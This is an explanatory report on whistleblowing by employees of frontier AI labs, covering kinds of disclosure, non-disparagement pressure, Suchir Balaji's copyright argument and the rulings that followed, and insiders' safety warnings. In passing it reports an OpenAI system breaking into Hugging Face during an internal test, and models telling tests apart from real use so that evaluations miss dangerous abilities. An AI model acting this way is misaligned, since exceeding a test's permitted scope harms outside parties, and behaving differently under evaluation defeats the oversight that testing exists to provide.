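# Whistleblowing by employees of frontier AI labs about training practices, and the response of companies and Congress

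## What is whistleblowing at an AI lab?

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. In the AI industry, whistleblowers are typically researchers or engineers at a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most complaints concern training practices, a term that covers how a lab obtains its training data and how it trains, monitors and tests a model before and during use. Some insiders have objected that the data belonged to other people, while others think the labs are building something dangerous without adequate safeguards.

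Newspapers and politicians use the word more loosely than lawyers do. The headline of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The two descriptions could both be true, but neither determines whether the law protected anyone, which depends on what an insider said and to whom.

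### How a model is made, and where staff object

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages, which in practice overlap and repeat.

Training a model starts with collecting data from across the internet. Developers remove duplicates and some of the harmful content, then convert the rest into a format a model can learn from. Labs may also license material, pay people to write new examples, reuse what their customers type, and generate synthetic data. Objections at this stage tend to be about consent, copyright and quality. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the company's use of copyrighted material broke the law. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper that criticised, among other things, the huge and poorly documented collections of web text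 used to train language models.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections (the "weights") whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. These large training runs are much of what staff want slowed when they ask a lab to slow down. More than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slower pace, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

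In post-training, developers refine the base model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Somebody at the company has to choose what to reward, so complaints about how a chatbot behaves often lead back to this stage. A former xAI engineer who sued in June 2026 says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

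Developers alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability. A model that can operate a computer can also do damage during the test itself. During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, named the break-in as one of the reasons for his concern.

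Release is the last stage, though a lab may use a model internally long before then and continues to monitor and update it afterwards. Jan Leike, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, left in 2024, complaining that the company put "shiny products" first. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in early 2026 over what it might do with ChatGPT users' conversations. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she feared that an advertising business built on them would give the company reasons to shape users' behaviour.

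### Four acts under one name

An insider with one of these objections can do four rather different things about it, and press reports often call all four whistleblowing.

The mildest form of whistleblowing is an internal objection, made to a manager, an executive or the board. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, urged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo later said that Altman claimed to agree and that very little changed. A written internal objection is good evidence because its author wrote it before any public quarrel, for readers who knew the facts, and because it shows what management had heard by a given date. But outsiders rarely get to read it unless someone leaks it or a lawsuit makes it public.

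An insider can also report to a regulator or to Congress. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2024. Officials may be able to obtain the company's documents and check the insider's account against them. Members of Congress can request information in a letter of inquiry, which the recipient may lawfully decline to answer, or Congress can issue a subpoena, a formal order to produce documents or testify that it can enforce if the recipient refuses. The "demand for transparency" that Casar promised to send OpenAI would be a letter, which the company could decline to answer.

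Insiders can also disclose new information to the press or to an outside group, which have no official power. Anyone can test the claims once they are public, but the insider and the journalist chose which documents to show. At AI labs, it is not always clear what counts as this kind of disclosure, because the labs themselves invite outsiders in. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. Contact with METR was therefore part of some employees' jobs, and people now dispute whether some of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 went beyond the contact their jobs allowed.

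The fourth act is a public resignation that reveals nothing new. Coxon's is the clearest case. A New York Times article carried by The Irish Times in September 2026 noted that, for people in the field, his message "was not new". One Anthropic colleague wrote in a staff chat, "It's just public-facing now." People who do this are better described as public critics, meaning current or former employees who openly criticise their employer, whether or not they reveal anything. A public critic does not have to resign. In the same week, Evan Hubinger, still a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at above 10 per cent, and staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements under their own names.

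This last kind of speech is real evidence about what the speakers believe, because they are informed people who gave up well-paid jobs to say they are frightened. The chat messages suggest that many of their colleagues agreed. But it is weak evidence about any particular training run, because it includes no document that can be authenticated or event that can be dated.

One person often takes several of these steps. Kokotajlo appealed to Altman, then resigned, then spoke to the press. Earlier whistleblowers in other industries followed a similar pattern. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half made their first report outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report outside it. The sample is small and consists of well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded,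 so the exact figures deserve little weight. However, Beri and Baker note that other research has also found that whistleblowers tend to move from internal to external reporting.

Legally, the label "whistleblower" matters less than whether the insider made a protected disclosure, which is a report whose content, recipient and author all meet a statute's conditions. Retaliating against someone for a protected disclosure is unlawful, and retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats, and loss of pay or equity. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, that existing protections tend to apply when the whistleblower raises an appropriate topic and follows the established reporting procedure. Under many statutes, the appropriate topic is a violation of law. This leaves a gap at AI labs, where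 much of what worries staff is legal. For example, a lab that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any statute.

A report to a regulator about a legal violation fits these conditions best. Whether an internal objection fits depends on the statute. A disclosure to a newspaper can easily fail the condition on recipients, and a resignation letter about the general direction of the industry is likely to fail the conditions on both recipient and topic. A bill in Congress would expand the covered topics to include an AI company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

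### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Whistleblowing matters more because people outside the labs mostly can't check training practices for themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their leading models. The average score for disclosing how they acquired their training data was 31%. Google and Meta got 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. The average for disclosing properties of the data, such as its size and languages, was 15%. Meta got 20% and the other four companies got zero. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests used to grade their models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model had seen the test questions during training.

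The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from stricter criteria, since Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of their indicators and tightened others. But they also found that companies had stopped publishing some information. They point to ongoing copyright suits as a motive for withholding details about training data, since a lab that describes its sources may be helping the plaintiffs.

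The public and policymakers know particularly little about models that a lab uses only internally, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside testers provide some of the missing information, but the labs set the conditions for their work. Bommasani and colleagues report that terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and that researchers who break them risk a ban or even legal action. METR and Redwood Research, the second safety organisation that OpenAI allowed to see its Hugging Face records, called their own investigation "brief".

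Labs have decent reasons for some of this secrecy, including protecting trade secrets and not showing attackers where a system is weak. But the secrecy means that most of what the public knows about a lab's training practices is what the lab chose to publish, and employees are the main alternative source. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% of whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault, and at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing.

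### What binds an insider

The same employees have signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal confidential information. Companies in every industry use NDAs, and even critics of the labs accept that trade secrets deserve protection. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019), a law-review article, describes Christopher Wylie, who exposed the harvesting of Facebook profiles by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to have risked liability by breaking an NDA.

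A non-disparagement agreement goes further than an NDA, because it forbids criticising the company even with public facts. A resignation letter that reveals nothing new could well breach a non-disparagement agreement, even though it doesn't breach an NDA.

The risk of losing money gives such an agreement its force. Much of a lab employee's pay can come as equity (shares, or units that work like shares), and vested equity is the part the employee has already earned. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had removed the provision from its recent exit papers. A few weeks later 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published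 an open letter asking labs to drop non-disparagement terms, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and tolerate open criticism. They also asked labs to promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after the official channels had failed.

Equity can keep people quiet without any contract clause. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, says that fear of forfeiting it deters employees from alerting the US government to dangerous activity. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a subtler pressure, which is that when everybody gains from a product launch or a rise in the company's value, a person who raises a problem costs colleagues money. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning stock-market flotations as of September 2026, which can only increase the pressure.

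A foreign researcher whose visa depends on their employer may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers from abroad S visas, which the United States grants to people who supply information to law enforcement.

### The main people

Each line below gives a person's principal act and its subject. Where the company disputes what happened, the entry follows the insider's account.

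| Person | Lab and year | Act | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, 2020 | Internal objection | Data |
| Suchir Balaji | OpenAI, 2024 | Disclosure to the press | Data |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Public resignation | Safety |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2023–24 | Internal objection, then public resignation | Safety |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, 2024 | Testimony to Congress | Safety |
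| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, 2026 | Public resignation | Data (users' conversations) |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Public resignation | Safety |
| Former engineer | xAI, sued 2026 | Internal objection | Safety |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Public resignation | Safety |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, 2026 | Contact with outside groups; denies leaking | Safety |
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI, 2026 | Contact with an outside group, as part of his job | Safety |
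| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, 2026 | Internal objection | Safety |

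## What did insiders say about training data, and does Suchir Balaji's argument hold?

Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years, made probably the most detailed public objection to a frontier lab's training data. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, recruited him straight out of university. Balaji worked on WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that looked up answers on the web, and Schulman later wrote that the project wouldn't have succeeded without him. Balaji also helped gather and organise the internet data that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

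He gave copyright little thought at the time. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he said later, according to PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company’s Data Scraping Practices* (2024). He thought harder about it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the research became a commercial product. The New York Times' *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* reports that he concluded OpenAI's use of copyrighted data was illegal and chatbots were damaging the internet. He feared that they would ruin the businesses of the people and websites whose work they were trained on. He left OpenAI in August 2024 and gave the Times a series of interviews, which it published on 23 October. His essay *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (2024), posted on his own website with the same date, sets out his legal reasoning.

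Balaji was a well-informed public critic, but he revealed no new inside facts about OpenAI in the interviews or the essay. He had handled GPT-4's training data, yet he wrote that ChatGPT's training data "is not publicly known" and argued from published studies. He added that he wasn't claiming OpenAI had trained on the websites he used as examples. He may have been keeping to a confidentiality agreement, but an outsider could have written the essay, so its value depends on its reasoning.

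The New York Times mentioned an earlier critic who had made similar arguments, a former vice president of Stability AI, a London company that makes image and audio generators. This was Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned in 2023 because he disagreed with the company's view that training on copyrighted work is fair use. He too was objecting to a legal position, which didn't require secret documents.

Balaji might still have supplied evidence later in the copyright lawsuit that the Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. On 18 November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers named him among several people, including other current and former OpenAI employees, who might hold relevant documents. He had said he would testify against the company.

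Police found Balaji, 26, dead in his San Francisco apartment on 26 November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the city's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide and that police had found no evidence of foul play. The full autopsy report in February 2025 reached the same conclusion. His parents reject the findings of both the medical examiner and the police and commissioned their own investigation, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a full inquiry. Both authorities stood by their conclusions as of April 2025. OpenAI said it was "devastated" by the news of his death.

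### The legal argument

US law lets the owner of a copyright control who may copy the work, and training a model involves making copies. Balaji accepted that a chatbot's answers rarely look much like any one text in its training data. His complaint was about the copies that OpenAI made in order to train the model. Those copies are lawful if they count as fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 tells courts to consider four factors:

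1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the copier used, relative to the whole
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value

Courts weigh all four together. Balaji thought that market effect and purpose usually matter most, so he started with those.

Balaji's main evidence of market harm was a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The site's traffic fell by about 12% after the release of ChatGPT. Users also posted fewer questions on each topic, and the average age of the accounts asking them rose, which suggests that newcomers were leaving or not joining. There was no similar decline on Reddit. He also cited Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares fell 40% after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

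This is decent evidence that ChatGPT competes with some websites, but it doesn't show that copying those websites caused the harm. A chatbot trained on programming manuals and open-source code might have drawn just as many people away from Stack Overflow. Linking the lost traffic to the copying would require showing that the model competes better because it trained on Stack Overflow's answers, and Balaji had no comparison that showed this.

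He also argued that unlicensed training deprives copyright owners of licence fees. Model developers such as OpenAI and Google had signed deals to train on material from Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, so a market for training data existed. The usual objection is that this argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law required the developer to pay one. A developer could also buy a licence for other reasons, such as convenient access to the data or avoiding a lawsuit.

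Balaji went back to *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about a biography of George Washington. The judge wrote that a reviewer may quote a book at length to criticise it, but may not copy the most important parts so that the review replaces the book. Modern courts also consider whether a copy replaces the original. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, an appeals court let Google scan whole books to build a search engine, partly because the short extracts shown to users were no real substitute for the books. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the first fair-use factor is likely to weigh against a commercial use that has much the same purpose as the original, unless the copier has some other justification.

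ChatGPT has so many uses that its purpose is hard to name, so Balaji asked a narrower question. He asked whether ChatGPT harms its sources by substituting for them or less directly, as a harsh review harms a book. His example was a programmer who wants to know why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. Stack Overflow and ChatGPT answer this in different words, but someone who has read one answer doesn't need the other. Balaji thought it "pretty obvious" that most of the harm came from this kind of substitution.

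Balaji spent little time on the second fair use factor, the nature of the work. Copyright protects creative writing more strongly than factual writing, and the internet contains plenty of both, so he doubted that this factor would help OpenAI much.

### How much of an answer comes from the training data?

Balaji used mathematics to analyse the third factor, the amount of a work used. He saw two ways to read it. OpenAI fed complete works into the model, which counts against fair use, but the model almost never reproduces one, which could count in favour.

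Balaji thought the second reading was too generous, because copyright covers an author's creative choices as well as the exact words. If it covered only exact words, anyone could get around it with a few small changes. He compared a novelist to a collage artist, who owns the rights to the arrangement but not to the pictures underneath. A novelist likewise earns protection by choosing and arranging words that already exist. Balaji used information theory, which offers a way to count choices, to estimate how many of an author's choices pass from the training data into a chatbot's answers.

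Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text has an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. That is far less than it would be if all 26 letters were equally likely, because a reader can usually guess the next letter from the ones before it.

Let X be the training data and Y the model's outputs, and write H for entropy. The "mutual information" of X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

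I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the randomness left in the outputs once the training data is fixed. Balaji wanted to know how large the shared information is compared with everything in the original. He called this the relative mutual information, or RMI:

RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

If the RMI is 0, the outputs took nothing from the training data. If it is 1, they took everything.

Two of the three quantities needed here can be estimated. H(Y|X) is usually easy, because a trained model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. H(X) is harder, but Shannon's work on English gives a rough value. The third, H(Y), describes how much the outputs would vary across all the datasets OpenAI might have used. Nobody can train a model on every possible dataset, and Balaji called H(Y) intractable.

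He dealt with the problem by assuming that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). A model that fits its training data perfectly has outputs exactly as varied as the data, he reasoned, while a poorly fitted one adds noise and so makes them more varied. On that assumption, H(X) can replace H(Y) in the formula, which gives a minimum value for the RMI:

RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

For H(X), Balaji used 0.95 bits per character, the midpoint of Shannon's range. He then measured the entropy of ChatGPT's answers to a few sample questions and estimated that between 73% and 94% of these outputs corresponded to information in the training data. Working backwards, the lower percentage implies an answer with an entropy of about 0.26 bits per character:

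1 − 0.26 / 0.95 ≈ 0.73

The higher percentage implies an entropy of about 0.06 bits per character, which means that ChatGPT was producing nearly the same text every time.

Balaji blamed this predictability on how developers train their models. Developers often train a model on the same text several times, and too much repetition makes the model memorise it. He demonstrated this by training GPT-2, a small older model, on some of Shakespeare's works and then prompting it with "First Citizen:". After one pass through the text, the model wrote new but incoherent lines. After five passes, it mixed memorised lines with new ones, and after ten it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*.

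The other cause he named was reinforcement learning from human ratings. Developers use it partly to reduce invented facts. These often result from randomness in how the model picks its words, so developers have a reason to make its outputs more predictable.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

If H(X), the figure for English, were 0.6 bits per character, the lower estimate would drop from 73% to about 57%. At 1.3 bits, it would rise to 80%. Either result would support Balaji's conclusion that the amount taken is "non-trivial", so this figure isn't the weak point in his argument.

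The assumption about H(Y) is a much bigger problem. Suppose a chatbot always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The answer is completely predictable, so H(Y|X) is zero and Balaji's formula gives 100%. But a chatbot trained on almost any other large collection of text would also say "Paris", so H(Y) is close to zero too, and so is the true mutual information. The formula can therefore return 100% when the answer reveals almost nothing about which texts the developer copied.

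Balaji's own programming example partly shares this difficulty. There is one correct explanation of why 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly wrong, and any competent model will give it. The wording could vary between datasets, so the true figure is probably above zero, but we can't use the formula to work out how far above. Balaji saw part of the problem, and warned that 73% to 94% could be an overestimate if reinforcement learning had made H(Y) smaller than H(X). But in the same passage he said it was easy to see that ChatGPT's jokes "are all memorized", because the model produced them nearly deterministically. The GPT-2 experiment shows that memorising text makes a model predictable, but predictability doesn't prove memorisation, since a model that has learned to prefer a few safe jokes would look the same.

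Under the third factor, a court considers how much of the original *work* someone took, and Balaji's definition of RMI accordingly puts the original in the denominator. But his percentage, which compares bits per character in the output with bits per character in English, is closer to the share of the *output* that came from the training data. These shares can differ greatly. At 0.95 bits per character, a novel of 500,000 characters contains about 475,000 bits. An answer of 1,000 characters copied straight from the novel contains about 950 bits, or 0.2% of the novel's total, but the per-character formula would still give 100%. The formula measures how much of the original someone took only if the output is about as long as the original.

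Besides, the "original" here is the whole training set, which has millions of authors, but a court looks at one copyrighted work at a time. An answer that draws a little from each of a thousand web pages might take almost nothing from any one of them.

Finally, mutual information measures everything the two texts share, including facts. Copyright protects an author's expression of facts, but not the facts themselves. To show that a chatbot's output infringes, a copyright owner must prove that the model had access to the work and that the output is "substantially similar" to it, as *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) explains. In April 2025, Sidney Stein, the judge in the Times case, applied this test to summaries that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had produced of articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom. According to *The Missing Fair Use Argument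 in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026), Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and he dismissed that claim. A good summary shares much of an article's information, so Balaji's measure would score it highly even if a court found, as Stein did, that it was not substantially similar to the article.

Balaji was trying to show that "the outputs are almost never copies" doesn't settle the third factor in OpenAI's favour, not to prove that the outputs infringe. He described his own calculation as "pretty rough", but he hardly needed it for this purpose, because his point that OpenAI copied whole works at the input stage was already a reasonable argument.

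### How lawyers and OpenAI replied

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, disagreed in the Times article that generative AI services violate copyright law. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, said in the same article that settling the matter might take a new law. Some months later, Hulbert told Fortune that Balaji's essay read like "the argument of a really smart non-lawyer" who lacked a thorough understanding of the subject. A second lawyer, whom the magazine didn't name, thought Balaji had misunderstood the law in some fundamental ways.

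None of these remarks identifies a particular mistake. The use of mutual information is one likely candidate. Another is that Balaji treated training a model and selling a chatbot built on it as one activity. He located the copying in the training and most of the harm in the sale. Whether the law should treat them as one use is unsettled, and much of the later litigation has depended on that question.

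OpenAI said it had trained its models on publicly available data, and that fair use and related international principles supported this. But most articles and posts that anyone can read for free are still under copyright, so OpenAI's defence, like Balaji's accusation, depended on whether the training was fair use.

### What judges have decided since

When Balaji wrote, no US court had decided whether training an AI system on copyrighted work was fair use. Later decisions have supported some of his reasoning but contradicted his overall conclusion that none of the four fair use factors seemed to favour OpenAI.

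*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the case most favourable to Balaji. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a competing AI search tool. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with several relevant opinions, and used thousands of headnotes to phrase the questions. Ross trained its tool on the memos and never showed the headnotes to users. In February 2025, a district judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, according to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes To Train AI Legal Search Competitor*.

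The Third Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* goes through the court's reasoning on each fair use factor, and much of that reasoning resembles Balaji's.

| Factor | Balaji on ChatGPT, 2024 | Third Circuit on Ross, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use, because ChatGPT is commercial and produces substitutes | Against, because the tool was commercial and did the same job as Westlaw |
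| Nature of the work | Unlikely to support fair use strongly | In favour, because the headnotes were mostly factual |
| Amount used | Does not clearly support fair use | Against, because Ross copied whole headnotes without needing to |
| Market effect | Against, because of lost traffic and lost licence fees | Against, because of a rival product and lost licence fees |

The judges counted the lost market for licensing headnotes to train AI as a harm, which was one of Balaji's more contestable arguments. They also based their view of the third factor on copying at the input stage alone, without asking how much of the headnotes appeared in Ross's results.

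But Ross's tool only found existing court opinions and couldn't write anything. The Third Circuit said in a footnote that this set it apart from the models in the OpenAI litigation. Ross also had an easy alternative, since the opinions themselves are free to copy. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* notes that the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and left the larger questions about generative AI open. One is whether lost licence fees should count against a developer whose use is highly "transformative", the courts' word for a use with a new purpose or character.

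*Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, did concern a generative model, and its ruling on training went against Balaji's argument. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of lawfully acquired books to train its models was fair use. He called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype's *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025) argues that Alsup confused two meanings of "transformative". A technology can transform society without being transformative in the copyright sense, which on this view requires the new use to relate back to the original work, as a parody or a review does. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI’s Illusory Case for Fair Use*, disputes that precedents such as Google Books cover AI training and that a model learns only unprotected information about the works it trains on.

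Anthropic had also obtained books from pirate sources, and Alsup held that authors could sue over those copies even though training was fair use. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The settlement sets no precedent, but it shows how expensive pirated data can be for a lab. Unfortunately, Balaji's essay doesn't discuss where OpenAI got its copies, the kind of fact that someone who organised training data would know but an outsider would struggle to find out.

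Court papers in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by a group of authors over Meta's Llama models, showed that Meta employees had objected internally to the use of pirated books. Unlike Balaji and Newton-Rex, they objected to a specific practice inside the company, and the public learned of it only because the authors sued.

Judge Vince Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta on training in June 2025, finding the use transformative on the evidence before him. He also wrote at length that a future plaintiff might well win by proving "market dilution", in which AI-generated substitutes compete with human work and reduce its value, even if no individual output copies anything. Balaji made a similar point about the two answers to the programming question, which served the same need without resembling each other. Chhabria's remarks weren't needed for his decision, so they don't bind other judges, but they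 gave the idea more judicial support than it had when Balaji published his essay.

The US Copyright Office had made a similar argument about market harm in a draft report the month before. The report isn't binding, but the authors suing Meta filed a copy and urged the court to follow it. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* criticises the office for adopting a theory of harm that no court had endorsed, a complaint that Chhabria's opinion made partly out of date. The article also accuses the office of confusing the use of works to train a model with the use of the model to create similar works, an objection that applies to Balaji's argument too.

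### The case in which Balaji might have testified

*New York Times v. OpenAI* could settle more of this, because it concerns the company and product Balaji wrote about. Other news organisations have joined the Times, and together they assert rights in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

The strongest evidence for Balaji's view of substitution, which he never got to use, came out during this case. According to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products posed an "existential threat" to publishers. He called the products "largely substitutive, period" and expected them to become more so as they improved. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and co-defendant, found that click-through rates to the Times and the Daily News were 83–93% lower from its Copilot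 chatbot than from its ordinary search engine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that people use chatbots to get information without visiting the underlying source.

Some of the documents read like internal objections. In January 2023 Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, wrote that millions of people would soon see large models as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* quotes this and his warning that the companies' product threatened "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers". The comment about theft at least partly predicts how the public would react, so it isn't necessarily Hecht's own view, but his economic argument is almost the same as Balaji's.

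The plaintiffs chose these extracts to help their case, and an executive who calls a product "substitutive" isn't offering a legal opinion. Some legal experts Digiday consulted thought the documents were damaging but not decisive. The comparison of click-through rates measures what happens when a chatbot answers a question in place of a list of links. A chatbot can do that by fetching a news article when someone asks, whether or not the developer trained the model on it. So the figures support Balaji's claim that chatbots replace websites more clearly than his claim that training caused the damage.

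The filings also include an exchange in which Nick Ryder, an OpenAI researcher, told the company's president, Greg Brockman, about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman replied "ah nice". The exchange alone doesn't establish that OpenAI used such a method to collect training data, but if it did, the company could face questions about how it acquired the data, as Anthropic did over pirated books.

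OpenAI's best numbers concern the third fair use factor. According to its brief, as reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, attempts to extract the plaintiffs' works from its models produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of them. Those copies contained, on average, less than 4.4% of the work's text. In the Google Books case, the plaintiffs' experts had extracted 16%, and Google still won. These are one party's figures, but they measure how much of each work the models reproduce, which Balaji's 73% to 94% doesn't. They don't answer his other point, that OpenAI copied each work in full to begin with.

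OpenAI also points out that more than 95% of the Times works at issue date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. It argues that some of them, such as sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, have only thin copyright protection. The nature of the works, a factor Balaji passed over quickly, does help the company here. But he was probably right that it won't decide the outcome, since the Third Circuit also gave it little weight.

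The Trump administration has sided with OpenAI. In a filing of 1 September 2026, the Justice Department wrote that the creative possibilities and public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", as reported in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* (Durkin Richer, 2026). In answer to Balaji's argument, this accepts that there may be competitive harm but holds that the benefits matter more. To show that language models already help researchers make breakthroughs, the department cites announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't disinterested sources (United States, 2026). A spokesperson for the Times replied that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for the material they use, according to *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

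On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 court filings that supported it, including the US government's. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company mentioned none of the briefs supporting the publishers. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, which had asked the day before to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If Judge Stein took that view, Balaji would be right about much of the harm but wrong about which act made it unlawful.

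The publishers have had setbacks too. OpenAI's own log of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists a 6 October order granting the company's motion over a study whose funding the plaintiffs' lawyers had failed to disclose. The plaintiffs withdrew the study. They still oppose OpenAI's request for summary judgment and argue that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

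Judge Stein had not ruled as of 2 November 2026, and no federal appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Newton-Rex's former employer, Stability AI, is due to face a jury in April 2027 in a separate copyright case.

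## What did insiders say about safety in training and testing?

Critics of a lab's training data can often argue from published material, as Suchir Balaji did. Warnings about safety are harder to assess because most of the evidence is inside the labs. Some are claims about what a lab did, such as skipping a review or leaving a model unmonitored, and these can be checked against emails, logs or sworn testimony. Others are forecasts of catastrophe, such as a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which no company record could confirm or refute.

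The table sorts the main warnings on this basis. Claims about what colleagues believe count as statements about practice because a staff survey could test them, although it couldn't show that the fears are justified. A dash means the person made no forecast in that warning.

| Who | Statement about practice | Forecast of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, 2024 | OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and his team was short of computing power | – |
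| OpenAI staff, 2024 | OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024; Rosie Campbell, 2026 | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without review by the joint safety board | – |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | OpenAI did not properly monitor its newest models in testing | – |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Competition makes it hard for one lab to slow down alone | – |
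| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Labs put racing ahead of safety; executives voice more fear in private than in public | AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 |
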